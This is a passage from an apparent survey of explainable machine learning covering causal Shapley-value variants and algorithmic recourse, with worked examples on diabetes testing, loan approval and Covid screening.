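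In the two-thermometer example, let the temperature have a variance of 1, and let the outcome be the temperature plus noise, also with a variance of 1. All models that give the first thermometer a weight of $w$ and the second a weight of $1 - w$ predict equally well, and their reliance on the first is $1 + 2w^2$. If $w$ must lie between 0 and 1, reliance ranges from 1 to 3. This range correctly shows that a good model may use the first thermometer heavily or ignore it. But if the model class also includes $10x_1 - 9x_2$, the range extends to at least 201, and with unlimited weights it has no upper limit. The range therefore depends on the model class as well as the prediction problem.

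For a scientist, the main advantage is that the range doesn't require assuming an unbiased algorithm. If the class contains the optimal predictor, the Rashomon set does too, because no model has a lower loss. The range then includes the true marginal importance, expressed as a ratio. An analyst can't verify that the class contains the optimal predictor either, but can make this more plausible by choosing a larger class, which widens the range.

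Fisher and colleagues apply the idea to COMPAS, a proprietary program that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. They couldn't inspect the program, so they studied a flexible class of models that predict its scores from public criminal records in Broward County, Florida. They conclude that race, sex and possible proxies for them are probably not the dominant factors in the scores. This conclusion assumes that some accurate model in their class relies on these features as much as COMPAS does. It also applies only to COMPAS's scores and doesn't show what predicts reoffending.

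The range is hard to obtain in practice. Fisher and colleagues prove bounds on it that hold for finite samples, but they describe the resulting intervals as impractically wide and use a bootstrap instead. They also leave open how to compute the range for neural networks, where even finding the best model is an unsolved problem.

### Standards that an explanation could fail

Each of these methods defines the value a score should equal, so a score can be wrong. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, argue that much of the field does not define such a value. They describe an explanation as a statistic of a function. A set of Shapley values summarises a complicated function in a few numbers, just as a mean summarises a dataset in one. Such a statistic has an interpretation if it relates clearly to an intuitive concept that people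 already care about.

A counterfactual explanation does well by this standard because it answers the question of what would have to change for the model to give a different output. Bordt and colleagues think feature attributions generally do badly. The methods are all meant to show which features are important, but their results often differ, so they can't all formalise the same concept.

That conclusion is right, but it doesn't imply that each method lacks an interpretation. The mean and median of incomes also disagree, though both formalise the idea of a typical income. Statisticians don't consider either defective, because they know what each one measures. The same applies to marginal and conditional importance once an analyst has defined both quantities. The disagreement shows that asking what is "important" is too vague, which supports the demand to state the question first.

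Bordt and colleagues describe two ways to argue that a formula captures a concept. One is convergence, where different attempts to formalise the concept turn out to be equivalent, as happened with computability in the 1930s. The other is derivation, where we list properties that any formalisation should have and prove that only one formula has them. Shapley values seem to have a derivation, but their axioms don't settle the choice between marginal and conditional value functions, and the dispute over how to interpret Shapley values is about that choice.

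Their proposal can justify rejecting a method, but it can't show that a particular explanation is wrong. Two analysts who agree on what conditional importance means could still get different numbers, and would then need Molnar and colleagues' error analysis. Bordt and colleagues also doubt that benchmarks can supply an interpretation. Nobody would benchmark the mean against the median to find out which is better. But benchmarks can show whether an estimator recovers a quantity that is already defined.

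In *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023), a list of misconceptions in the field, Freiesleben and König similarly object that researchers keep proposing explanation methods without clarifying their purpose, and then support them with benchmarks that only seem relevant. Requiring a stated purpose is a test of papers more than of explanations, because a method with a clear purpose may still give wrong answers.

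Watson's 2022 critique comes closer to a test of individual results. Besides the ambiguity about fidelity, he objected that most methods disregard error rates and severe testing. A claim passes a severe test only if it would probably have failed had it been false. The deletion test in the suppressor example was not a severe test of the claim that the suppressor carries information about the target, because the explanation passed even though the claim was false. An interval for conditional importance could provide a more severe test. If such intervals rarely exclude zero for features that add nothing, an interval that does exclude zero is evidence that the feature adds something. But the uncorrected intervals in the table above show that the real error rate can be 75% when the nominal rate is 5%, so an analyst has to check the rate before relying on it.

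Haufe and colleagues propose a six-step process that starts from what the users of an explanation need to know and continues through a formal definition of the problem to methods, proofs and tests on data with known answers. It overlaps with the five steps of Freiesleben and colleagues, but puts less emphasis on intervals and more on stating in advance what a correct explanation must satisfy. The SAP is one such requirement, and an explanation can clearly fail it. But as the product of two features showed, a useful explanation can fail it too, so a formal criterion makes errors detectable only if it matches the user's question.

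Official guidelines mostly address a different problem. The German pre-standard DIN SPEC 92001-3 covers approaches to explainability over an AI system's life cycle, and a joint focus group of the World Health Organization and the International Telecommunication Union has compiled methods for assessing data and models in health care. Such guidance can help a hospital decide who needs an explanation and at what stage, but neither document seems to define a quantity that an inspector could use to show that a particular explanation is wrong. A hospital could therefore follow the guidance and still report that cholesterol is important because one random forest happened to use it.

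## Adding causal knowledge to feature attributions

An analyst can name an estimand, estimate it precisely and still mislead a doctor. Martin and Haufe show how this can happen with a patient who takes a blood test for diabetes after ignoring a request to skip breakfast. Let $Y$ be 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0 otherwise, let $C$ be the carbohydrate in the breakfast, in grams, and let $G$ be the measured glucose:

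$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U.$$

In this example, 15% of patients have diabetes. Carbohydrate intake at breakfast follows a normal distribution with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 25, and the noise $U$ has a standard deviation of 10. Diabetes, carbohydrate intake and $U$ are independent. A structural causal model is a set of equations like this, which gives each variable as a function of its direct causes and noise.

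### Why a large breakfast looks protective

Suppose the test shows a glucose level of 150. After a breakfast with 60 g of carbohydrate, we would expect about 109 without diabetes and 149 with it, so the reading points strongly to diabetes. After 120 g, we would expect 133 or 173. The reading is now closer to the value for a healthy patient, and most patients are healthy to begin with. Bayes' rule gives

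$$P(Y = 1 \mid G, C) = \sigma\bigl(0.4\,(G - 0.4\,C - 105) - \log(0.85/0.15)\bigr),$$

where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1 + e^{-t})$. The probability of diabetes is 99.9% after the smaller breakfast and 5% after the larger one. Without knowing about breakfast, it is 92%.

These probabilities are correct, and a doctor should take breakfast into account, but scores computed from them can mislead. Martin and Haufe use Shapley values with $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_S]$, the conditional value function of an optimal model. For the patient who ate 120 g, revealing breakfast first leaves the probability at 15%, while revealing it after glucose lowers the probability from 92% to 5%. Breakfast's Shapley value is the average of these two changes, −0.44, and glucose's is 0.34. A reader could easily conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

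Breakfast and diabetes both raise glucose, so glucose is a collider here, and breakfast is a suppressor. More data would only make the estimate of −0.44 more precise.

### Intervening on the context

Martin and Haufe propose causal context Shapley values, or cc-Shapley values. They treat the feature that is getting a score differently from the features already revealed, which they call its context. The analyst observes the feature but sets the context by intervention:

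$$I_{do(S)}(X_j) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_j, do(S)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(S)].$$

The score is the average of this quantity over all contexts $S$, with the usual Shapley weights.

Breakfast has two possible contexts. In the empty context, learning about breakfast leaves the probability of diabetes at 15%, so the difference is zero. In the other context, we set glucose to 150 by replacing the equation for $G$ with $G = 150$. Neither diabetes nor breakfast affects glucose any more, so its value carries no information about them. The probability of diabetes is therefore 15% whether or not we know about breakfast. The difference is zero in both contexts, so breakfast scores zero.

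Glucose keeps its score of 0.34. Nothing in the model causes breakfast, so setting breakfast has the same effect as observing it. The information about breakfast now counts only towards the interpretation of glucose.

After this repair, the scores generally no longer add up to the difference between a patient's risk and the average risk. For the patient with the larger breakfast, the ordinary scores add up to −0.10, the difference between a 5% risk and the average of 15%, but the cc-Shapley scores add up to 0.34. Martin and Haufe acknowledge this drawback and argue that removing the bias requires treating the feature and its context differently. Even so, a doctor shouldn't read 0.34 as the amount by which the test raised this patient's risk, because it is the average of a rise of 77 percentage points if she doesn't know about breakfast and a fall of 10 points if she does.

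A nonzero score doesn't imply a causal effect either. Glucose gets a score of 0.34, but in this example diabetes raises glucose, not the reverse. If rain and umbrellas are both features in a model of traffic, umbrellas keep half of the score they would get alone, even though they don't cause traffic.

### Theorems and experiments

Martin and Haufe's main theorem is that a feature scores zero if no open path in the causal graph connects it to the target. An intervention removes arrows, which can't open a closed path. The statistical association property follows if the graph is faithful, meaning that every independence in the data corresponds to the absence of an open path. A target equal to the product of two features, each 1 or −1, violates faithfulness because each feature has an arrow to the target but is independent of it. Each feature still gets a score of $x_1 x_2 / 2$.

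Two further results show when intervening on the context features matters. If these features cause neither the target nor the feature being scored, they drop out of the calculation. If the target causes none of the features involved and nothing else confounds their relationship with the target, intervening on the context is the same as observing it. The correction therefore matters most in problems such as diagnosis, where the target causes the features.

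The experiments mostly illustrate these results. In the first, Martin and Haufe generated 3,000 random linear models with eight features and drew 30,000 records from each. They compared one feature's regression coefficient on its own with its coefficient in the context of a second feature. When the second feature acted mainly as a collider, observing it usually moved the coefficient far from its original value, while intervening on it left the coefficient unchanged. They learned the graphs with an algorithm called DirectLiNGAM rather than giving the method the true ones. This was a favourable test, because DirectLiNGAM is designed for linear models with non-Gaussian noise, which they had used to generate the data.

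In another synthetic example, a higher body mass index (BMI) raises the risk of diabetes, and both BMI and diabetes raise two measures of blood sugar. The risk of diabetes is 12% at a BMI of 25 and 27% at 35. Ordinary Shapley values nevertheless make a high BMI appear to lower the risk. The cc-Shapley value for a BMI of 35 is about 0.14, the difference between 27% and the average risk of 13%.

The third test used measurements of eight proteins and a published graph of how they affect each other. The task was to predict the level of one, PKA, from the other seven. Ordinary Shapley values were negative for many high values of P38 and mixed or negative for PKC, although PKC has a slight positive association with PKA. The cc-Shapley values preserved that association. But Martin and Haufe computed both sets of scores on 10,000 records generated from a model they had fitted to the published graph,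 so the test can't show whether the graph is right. Agreement with a one-feature analysis doesn't prove correctness either, as the product example shows.

The scores also take a lot of computation to calculate. With 20 features, each feature has more than 500,000 possible contexts, and each context requires two fitted models. These models predict the target from different sets of features, so the scores describe the data-generating process rather than any model a hospital has deployed.

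### Asymmetric and causal Shapley values

Other methods require less causal knowledge but answer different questions. In *Asymmetric Shapley values*, Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019) keep the conditional value function but allow only orders in which known causes are revealed before their effects. The analyst can supply as much of this ordering as she knows. With no causal knowledge, the result is the ordinary Shapley value.

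In the breakfast example, carbohydrate must come before glucose. For an optimal model, this gives carbohydrate a score of zero and glucose −0.10, which add up to the correct total. Martin and Haufe accept that the method works here, but they object to how it treats intermediate variables. Suppose an infection raises a patient's temperature, which raises a thermometer reading. The reading has to come last and scores zero, because it adds no information once the temperature is known. If the causal arrows were reversed, the first variable in the chain would get credit for everything it predicts. Whether this is a defect depends on whether the analyst wants to know what the reading adds or what it indicates on its own.

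Frye and colleagues applied their method to a neural network that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. They required age, sex, native country and race to come before the eight other features, which allows only one in 495 of the possible orders. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it predicts later features such as occupation and working hours. Putting those four features first is a good use of partial knowledge, since a person's occupation doesn't cause their age or native country. Reading the scores causally would be less safe if hidden factors affected both the early and late features, because the method conditions on features instead of intervening on them.

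Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, do intervene. Their value function is

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)],$$

the average output of the model after we set the revealed features in the world and let this affect the others. The analyst supplies a partial causal order and puts features whose order she doesn't know in the same group. For each group, she must also say whether its features are related because of a hidden common cause or because they affect each other. The *shapr* (2025) package implements the method for R and Python and asks for the same information.

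Causal knowledge can determine whether marginal or conditional scores are appropriate. In the earlier example, the model is $f(x) = x_1$, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ have a correlation of 0.9 and both equal 1. If $x_2$ causes $x_1$, the causal scores are 0.55 and 0.45, the same as the conditional scores. If $x_1$ causes $x_2$, or a hidden variable causes both, the same data and model give causal scores of 1 and 0, which match the marginal scores.

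Heskes and colleagues also explained predicted bicycle rentals on two days in 2012 when the temperature was about 13°C, one in October and one in December. The predictions were similar, at 6,117 and 6,241. Marginal scores were almost the same for both days and attributed the predictions mainly to temperature. Asymmetric scores gave most of the credit to season, while causal scores divided it between season and temperature. No experiment on rentals could show that one division of the credit is correct.

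In the breakfast example, causal Shapley values again give the score of −0.44. Martin and Haufe count this as an error, but it is an error only if we read the score as a statement about diabetes. The model's output does fall if we hold glucose at 150 and increase the carbohydrate. In *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025) stress that although a model's inputs always cause its prediction, they rarely cause the attribute it predicts.

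Replacing the output $f(X)$ with the target $Y$ in the value function gives the do-Shapley values that Jung and colleagues proposed in 2022. Breakfast and glucose then both score zero, because neither causes diabetes in this example. This is the right answer for someone who wants to prevent diabetes, but it doesn't help a doctor interpret the test.

### Giving credit to arrows

Wang, Wiens and Lundberg (2020), in *Shapley Flow*, object that a single score per feature merges the feature's direct effect on the model with its effects through other features. They instead score each arrow in the causal graph. An arrow's score measures how the model's output changes when the variable at the arrow's end receives the new value of the variable at its start. The graph covers the model and its inputs, and they treat any other influence on an input as noise.

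We can apply this to the log-odds of diabetes, which are linear in the breakfast example. The patient who ate 120 g and has a glucose level of 150 has log-odds 6.8 higher than one who ate 60 g and has a level of 109.

| Path to the model's output | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| Breakfast, directly | −9.6 |
| Breakfast, through glucose | +9.6 |
| Other influences on glucose, including diabetes | +6.8 |

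The extra 60 g raised glucose by 24 points, and the model subtracts the same amount, so breakfast's total effect is zero. The table also shows the auditor how the model uses breakfast, which the cc-Shapley score of zero would hide.

Wang and colleagues tested Shapley Flow on data from 9,932 people in a US nutrition survey. For a 40-year-old compared with a 35-year-old, conditional Shapley values gave age a score of −0.26, as if being older lowered the risk of death. The patient's magnesium level suggested someone even older, so revealing the actual age lowered the prediction. Marginal and asymmetric scores for age were positive, at 0.10 and 0.16. Shapley Flow also reproduced the direct and indirect effects in linear models without error. Wang and colleagues calculated the true effects from the same graph they gave the method, so this result shows that it follows its graph correctly. They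 describe their graph for the survey as an oversimplification.

The table below compares the methods. The scores are for the patient with a glucose level of 150 after 120 g of carbohydrate, and they assume an optimal model.

| Method | Causal input | Sets by intervention | Explains | Breakfast | Glucose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Shapley | partial order | nothing | output | 0 | −0.10 |
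| Causal Shapley | partial order, type of dependence in each group | all revealed features | output | −0.44 | 0.34 |
| do-Shapley | full graph | all revealed features | target | 0 | 0 |
| cc-Shapley | full graph | context only | target | 0 | 0.34 |
| Shapley Flow | full graph | one arrow at a time | output | per arrow | per arrow |

### Where the graph comes from

An analyst who doesn't know the graph can sometimes learn the direction of an arrow by testing for independence in the data. For example, breakfast and diabetes are independent, but they become associated once we know the glucose level. If there are no hidden common causes, this can happen only if both have arrows into glucose.

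In the BMI example, however, independence tests don't reveal the causal order, because every pair of variables is directly connected and there are no independences to find. The four variables have 24 possible causal orders, and a suitable model for any of them would fit the data equally well. Buijsman explains in *Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning* that independence tests can at best narrow the possibilities to a Markov equivalence class, which is a set of graphs that imply the same independences. With only two variables, they can't determine which one causes the other.

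Some algorithms always return a single graph, but they rely on further assumptions to choose it. Buijsman describes one, based on neural networks, that often returned different graphs for the same dataset. It found one true arrow in 54 of 100 runs and reversed it in 35. One incorrect connection appeared in 95 runs, so even consistent results can be wrong. *Causal SHAP* (2025) nevertheless bases its scores on a learned graph and gives zero to any feature without a path to the target. If the learned graph is missing an arrow, an important feature may get a score of zero.

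An expert's mistaken causal assumptions can bring back the error that cc-Shapley values were designed to remove. Suppose an analyst believes that diet and blood sugar both cause diabetes, so she draws arrows from breakfast and glucose to diabetes, and another from breakfast to glucose. Setting glucose to 150 then no longer makes breakfast independent of diabetes, and the cc-Shapley value for breakfast is −0.44 again. Her causal model can still reproduce the data exactly, so checking its fit would not reveal the mistake.

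Another problem is that the graph may omit a confounder. In the earlier example, a drug lowers every patient's risk of death but has no association with death because it goes mainly to severe cases. If the records omit severity and the analyst assumes no confounding, the drug's do-Shapley value is zero. Heskes and colleagues point out that even with a correct graph that includes the confounders, the data may not be able to answer every causal question. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (2020) proposes learning graphs that allow for unmeasured confounding among features. This avoids the false assumption of no confounding but doesn't supply the missing data on severity.

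### How much a wrong graph matters

*Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) reports one of the few direct tests of how errors in a causal graph affect feature attributions. It introduces a method that follows causal paths and evaluates it with 25%, 50% or 75% of the graph's arrows corrupted. Removing or reversing arrows made the scores substantially worse, but adding false ones barely did. In simulated gene data, errors confined to genes with no causal role did no harm.

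A likely reason is that an algorithm can learn from the data that an unnecessary arrow has almost no effect, but it can't use an arrow that is missing. This suggests including doubtful arrows when their direction is clear. But this advice doesn't apply to asymmetric Shapley values. Heskes and colleagues consider a model that outputs 1 if exactly one of two independent binary features is 1. When the output is 1, each feature gets a score of 1/4. If we add an arrow of zero strength from the first feature to the second, the asymmetric scores change to 0 and 1/2, although the data and the model haven't changed.

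*Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) tests changes to a census graph with 12 nodes and 26 arrows, and argues that scores should still respond to some changes in the graph, because a different causal order can change what the scores mean. An analyst therefore needs to know which arrows her conclusion depends on. Work on do-Shapley values has mostly addressed computation so far. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) acknowledges that its estimates are sensitive to errors in the graph, and *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) leaves the question for future research.

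One alternative is to report scores for more than one possible graph. *Improving Local Explainability by Learning Causal Graphs from Data* computes causal Shapley values for the graphs in a Markov equivalence class and lists them all. For the model $f(x) = x_1$ above, the list would contain 1 and 0 for one direction of the arrow and 0.55 and 0.45 for the other. Bjøru and colleagues similarly calculate intervals when domain knowledge only partly specifies the causal model. These results are less precise, but they show how much the scores depend on the choice of graph. Neither approach accounts for hidden confounders that the analyst has ruled out by assumption.

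### Whether methods without a graph avoid the problem

Wang and colleagues reply to critics that existing methods already make unstated causal assumptions. For example, marginal Shapley values correspond to a flat graph in which no feature affects another, so leaving out the graph would amount to assuming a particularly implausible one.

This is a strong reply to anyone who uses marginal scores to learn about patients, but not to someone auditing the model. Janzing and colleagues argue that changing one of the model's inputs leaves the others unchanged, so the flat graph is correct for questions about the model alone.

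The reply also doesn't show that a doubtful graph is better than none. Bucur (2025), who helped develop causal Shapley values, recommends adding causal information, including partial graphs, when it is available. An analyst without reliable causal information can still report associations and make no causal claim.

She may also need less of the graph than the methods formally require. To show that breakfast scores zero, it is enough to know that a test result causes neither diabetes nor breakfast. Setting the result would then leave both unchanged, whatever else affects them, so the score depends only on whether breakfast and diabetes are associated. The same reasoning shows that BMI has a positive score, even if she doesn't know how the two measures of blood sugar affect each other. It doesn't work for the drug, because the drug's effect can't be separated from the severity of the illness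 without information about how doctors chose whom to treat.

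## When advice based on a model changes the decision but not the outcome

When a bank refuses a loan, the applicant usually wants to know what to do next, and a list of importance scores doesn't show this. A counterfactual explanation seems more useful because it gives an alternative input that the model would accept. Researchers use the term algorithmic recourse for advice on what a person could change to obtain a different decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) distinguishes three uses of counterfactual explanations: understanding a decision, contesting it, and altering future decisions. An explanation that works for one of these uses can fail at another.

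Instead of weighing distance against the desired output, many methods require a different decision and look for the nearest input that gives one:

$$x^{\text{CF}} = \arg\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(x') \neq h(x), \; x' \in \mathcal{P},$$

where $h$ is the model's decision and $\mathcal{P}$ is an optional set of plausible inputs. The choice of the distance $d$ affects the answer. Counting the changed features favours a large change to one of them, while Euclidean distance favours small changes to several. Apart from $\mathcal{P}$, nothing in the formula refers to the data or to how one feature affects another.

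### Counterfactuals that no training example supports

A model can behave arbitrarily on inputs unlike its training data, as it can on shuffled records. For example, a random forest may approve loans in a small pocket of feature space where the training data contain no good borrowers, and the nearest counterfactual may lie in that pocket. *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2019) proposes a way to recognise such cases. A counterfactual is called justified if a continuous path connects it to a training example that the model classifies correctly, and the model gives the same output all along the path.

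Checking every path is impossible, so the procedure approximates a path by a chain of closely spaced points. To test the surroundings of an input $x$, it finds $a_0$, the nearest correctly classified training example from another class, and draws a ball around $x$ that just reaches $a_0$. It fills the ball with random points, keeps those that the model assigns to the same class as $a_0$, and uses a clustering algorithm to group the points that chains connect. Points in the same group as $a_0$ are justified. The other groups might still connect to a training example further away, so the procedure widens the search until every group has either reached one or stopped growing.

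On data about criminal reoffending, 81% of test cases had at least one unjustified counterfactual nearby, and on average 27% of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. For Boston house prices, the figures were 63% and 16% with a random forest but 29% and 6% with a support vector classifier, so the risk depends on the model as well as the data.

Laugel and colleagues then tried three published search methods on cases where at least a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. On the reoffending data, between 94% and 98% of the counterfactuals these methods returned were justified, but the share was as low as 67% on a synthetic dataset. Unjustified counterfactuals are therefore common near real cases, but these methods returned them less often than readers might expect from the 81% figure.

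A counterfactual can also meet this definition and still be impossible. A linear classifier separates the classes with a flat boundary, so a path connects any two inputs on the same side. Laugel and colleagues note that logistic regression therefore has no unjustified counterfactuals. But a counterfactual for a thirty-year-old could still require forty years of work experience. Passing the test shows only that the model treats the counterfactual like some case it classified correctly, and the counterfactual may not resemble any real person. The test also needs the training data, which an outside auditor may not have.

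### Actions have side effects

Even a realistic counterfactual can be poor advice. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) describes an applicant with a salary of \$75,000 and a bank balance of \$25,000. The lender's model approves a loan if the salary plus five times the balance is at least \$225,000. Her total is \$200,000, so she could reach the threshold with a salary of \$100,000 or a balance of \$30,000.

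Suppose, however, that people in her position save 30% of their salary:

$$X_1 = U_1, \qquad X_2 = 0.3\,X_1 + U_2,$$

where $X_1$ is salary, $X_2$ is the balance, and $U_1$ and $U_2$ are noise. Each extra dollar of salary then adds $1 + 5 \times 0.3 = 2.5$ dollars to the score, so she needs a raise of only \$10,000. If she followed the advice to earn \$100,000, she would exceed the threshold by \$37,500.

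Karimi and colleagues therefore search over interventions instead of inputs:

$$a^* = \arg\min_{a} \; \text{cost}(a; x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(x_a) \neq h(x),$$

where $a = do(X_I = \theta)$ sets the features in $I$ to the values $\theta$, and $x_a$ is what the applicant's features would become. They calculate $x_a$ in three steps. They first infer the applicant's noise from her record, which gives $U_2 = 25{,}000 - 0.3 \times 75{,}000 = 2{,}500$. They then replace the equation for salary with $X_1 = 85{,}000$. Finally, they recompute everything that depends on salary, which raises her balance to \$28,000 and her score to exactly \$225,000.

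They measure the cost of each change by dividing it by the feature's range in the data. On this measure, adding \$5,000 to the balance is about twice as large a change as the raise, but in plain dollars it is half as large. The lowest-cost action therefore depends on the cost function as well as the causal model, and neither shows whether she can get a raise.

Side effects can also work against the person who acts. A rice farmer who follows a counterfactual and moves uphill may see no improvement in the predicted yield, because 100 metres of extra altitude might lower the field's temperature by 1°C. Karimi and colleagues prove that changing only the features that differ in the counterfactual is guaranteed to produce it only if those features don't affect any others.

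The causal model also allows for features that people can change only indirectly. An applicant can't set her credit score directly, but it may rise if she saves more. Some actions add to a feature without cutting it off from its usual causes. For example, she can add to her savings by borrowing from her family while continuing to save from her salary.

Karimi and colleagues also tested their method on German credit data. For a 32-year-old man, the nearest counterfactual amounted to waiting six years. Their method recommended waiting one year and borrowing \$800 less, which also shortened the repayment period and took 42% less effort by their measure. For 50 rejected applicants, the older approach recommended actions that took on average 39% more effort with a logistic regression and 65% more with a decision tree. But they calculated the effects from linear equations fitted to an assumed graph,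 so the reliability of these comparisons depends on that graph.

### When the causal model is uncertain

*Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) shows that without the true structural equations we can't guarantee that an action will work. It proposes two methods that need less causal knowledge. One uses Gaussian processes to represent a range of plausible equations for a known graph. It then requires the model's expected output to clear the threshold by a margin:

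$$\mathbb{E}[h(X_a)] \geq 0.5 + \gamma \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[h(X_a)]},$$

where a larger $\gamma$ makes the advice more cautious. The other method doesn't try to infer the applicant's own noise. It averages over people who share her values for the features that the action doesn't affect.

In the loan example, salary affects the only other feature, savings, so this second method ignores the applicant's unusual thrift and treats her like everyone else. The typical balance at a salary of \$85,000 is \$25,500, which gives a score too low for approval. An average saver needs a salary of \$90,000 for an even chance of approval. With $\gamma = 1$ and a standard deviation of \$2,500 in savings, the recommended salary rises to about \$95,300. Uncertainty about the equations would therefore double the raise she is told to seek.

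Such a margin doesn't protect her if the graph is wrong. Suppose family wealth raises both salaries and balances, and a higher salary has no effect on savings. The raise to \$85,000 would then leave her balance at \$25,000 and her score at \$210,000, so the bank would refuse her again. A balance of \$30,000 would still be enough, because anyone who reaches a counterfactual gets the other decision from the same model, whatever the causal graph. Causal recourse can require a smaller change because it relies on side effects, and it can fail if they don't occur.

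Data often fit several causal graphs equally well, so in *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity*, Li, Sinnott and colleagues (2026) look for an action that works under all of them. In their mortgage example, the data can't show whether savings reduce debt or debt prevents saving. The easiest action under each graph fails under the other, but setting both savings and debt works under both and takes only slightly more effort.

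An action that works under every candidate graph may not exist. In a deliberately difficult example with 20 candidate graphs and only one feature that people can change, Li and colleagues instead accept an action if it works under graphs that carry a chosen share of the total weight. They found actions for all 100 people when the share was 60%, for 95 at 80%, and for 38 at 90%.

In a larger simulation with 1,000 people, relaxing the requirement increased the number who received a recommendation from 341 to 436. But the number whose recommendation worked under the true model fell from 251 to 184, so the success rate dropped from 74% to 42%. Some people probably received an easier, riskier action in place of one that would have worked. A lender could avoid this by relaxing the requirement only for people who would otherwise get no recommendation. Even the strict version failed for about a quarter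 of the people it advised, which suggests that errors in the fitted equations matter too. Because the method considers only graphs without hidden common causes, it would not detect the problem with family wealth.

### Acceptance without improvement

So far, the goal has been to get the loan approved. But the model only predicts whether the applicant will repay, and an action can change that prediction without changing her ability to repay. In *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022) call a favourable prediction "acceptance" and a favourable value of the target "improvement".

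Their example is a hospital that screens visitors for Covid. In the simulated version, half of the visitors are vaccinated. 91% of vaccinated visitors are free of Covid, compared with 9% of unvaccinated visitors, and symptoms match infection status in 95% of cases. A logistic regression fitted to these data admits everyone without symptoms. Since hiding symptoms with cough drops is easier than getting vaccinated, causal recourse recommends cough drops. Everyone who follows this advice gets in, and 95% of them have Covid.

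The causal graph doesn't prevent this mistake, because the constraint in causal recourse concerns only the model's output. König and colleagues replace it with a constraint on the target:

$$\min_{a} \; \text{cost}(a; x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(Y^{\text{post}} = 1 \mid do(a), x) \geq \bar\gamma,$$

where $Y^{\text{post}}$ is the target after the action, 1 is its favourable value, and $\bar\gamma$ is the required probability of improvement. The method recommends changing only causes of the target, so it would suggest vaccination and never cough drops.

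As before, one version uses the full structural equations to tailor the probability to the individual, while another uses the graph to estimate it for a group of similar people. The group estimate for vaccination is 91%. The individual estimate for an unvaccinated visitor with symptoms is 99.5% under König and colleagues' equations. Another set of equations that agrees with theirs on all observed data and every possible randomised trial gives about 90%. The individual estimate therefore depends on an assumption that the group estimate doesn't require.

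If the model is accurate, an action that leads to improvement should usually lead to acceptance too. König and colleagues prove that, for a suitable predictor, an action that leads to improvement with probability $\gamma$ leads to acceptance with probability at least $(\gamma - t)/(1 - t)$, where $t$ is the decision threshold. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and $t = 0.5$, this lower bound is 90%. An optimal ordinary model is suitable for the group version of the result if there are no hidden confounders, but for the individual version the decision-maker needs a special model that also uses the person's record from before the action.

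They compared three methods on four simulated datasets, in ten runs with 200 people each, and gave correct causal knowledge to the methods that needed it. The table shows the individual versions with a target probability of 90%. The refitted models were trained on the same data and had similar accuracy.

| Data | Method | Improved | Accepted | Accepted by refitted models | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
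| All features are causes | Counterfactual | 41% | 100% | 60% | 3.08 |
| | Causal recourse | 47% | 100% | 72% | 2.36 |
| | Improvement-focused | 90% | 100% | 98% | 3.70 |
| One feature is an effect | Counterfactual | 17% | 98% | 67% | 2.28 |
| | Causal recourse | 24% | 100% | 71% | 2.24 |
| | Improvement-focused | 91% | 100% | 100% | 3.00 |
| Programming skill | Counterfactual | 0% | 100% | 76% | 1.34 |
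| | Causal recourse | 0% | 100% | 70% | 0.10 |
| | Improvement-focused | 96% | 96% | 96% | 10.38 |
| Covid screening | Counterfactual | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.60 |
| | Causal recourse | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.55 |
| | Improvement-focused | 89% | 89% | 89% | 1.61 |

In the programming example, the first two methods told job applicants to polish their profiles on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The improvement-focused method told them to get a degree or more experience, which took about 100 times as much effort as causal recourse. Using only causes as features doesn't guarantee improvement either. When every feature was a cause, causal recourse moved people just past the 50% threshold, and about half of them improved.

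In every dataset, the refitted models accepted at least 60% of the people whose actions were aimed only at acceptance, and in the Covid data they accepted all of them. König and colleagues' conclusion that other models are unlikely to accept such people is therefore too strong. A visitor who only wants to enter the hospital does better by taking cough drops, at least until the hospital retrains its model on people who took them.

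### When people follow the advice and the model changes

Retraining on those people weakens the link between symptoms and infection. In the simulated hospital, the new model rejects unvaccinated visitors whether or not they have symptoms. Cough drops then change the decision only for people who were already vaccinated, about 13% of those who originally needed them.

In *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) study when advice undermines itself in this way. They call advice performatively valid if an optimal retrained model still accepts everyone the original model would have accepted after they followed the advice. Assuming no hidden confounders, they prove that advice can lose this property only if following it changes variables that the target affects, or if such variables influenced who received the advice or what it recommended.

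Features that are effects of the outcome can therefore cause problems even if nobody changes them directly. In one of their examples, 55% of applicants with a degree are qualified for a job, compared with 45% of those without. All applicants with a degree are active on GitHub, but those without one are active only if they are qualified. The model rejects applicants with neither a degree nor GitHub activity. If all the rejected applicants get a degree, only 18% of them become qualified. Once these applicants make up 20% of the training data, only 43% of active degree holders in the data are qualified. An optimal model then rejects all active degree holders, including people who had their degrees from the start.

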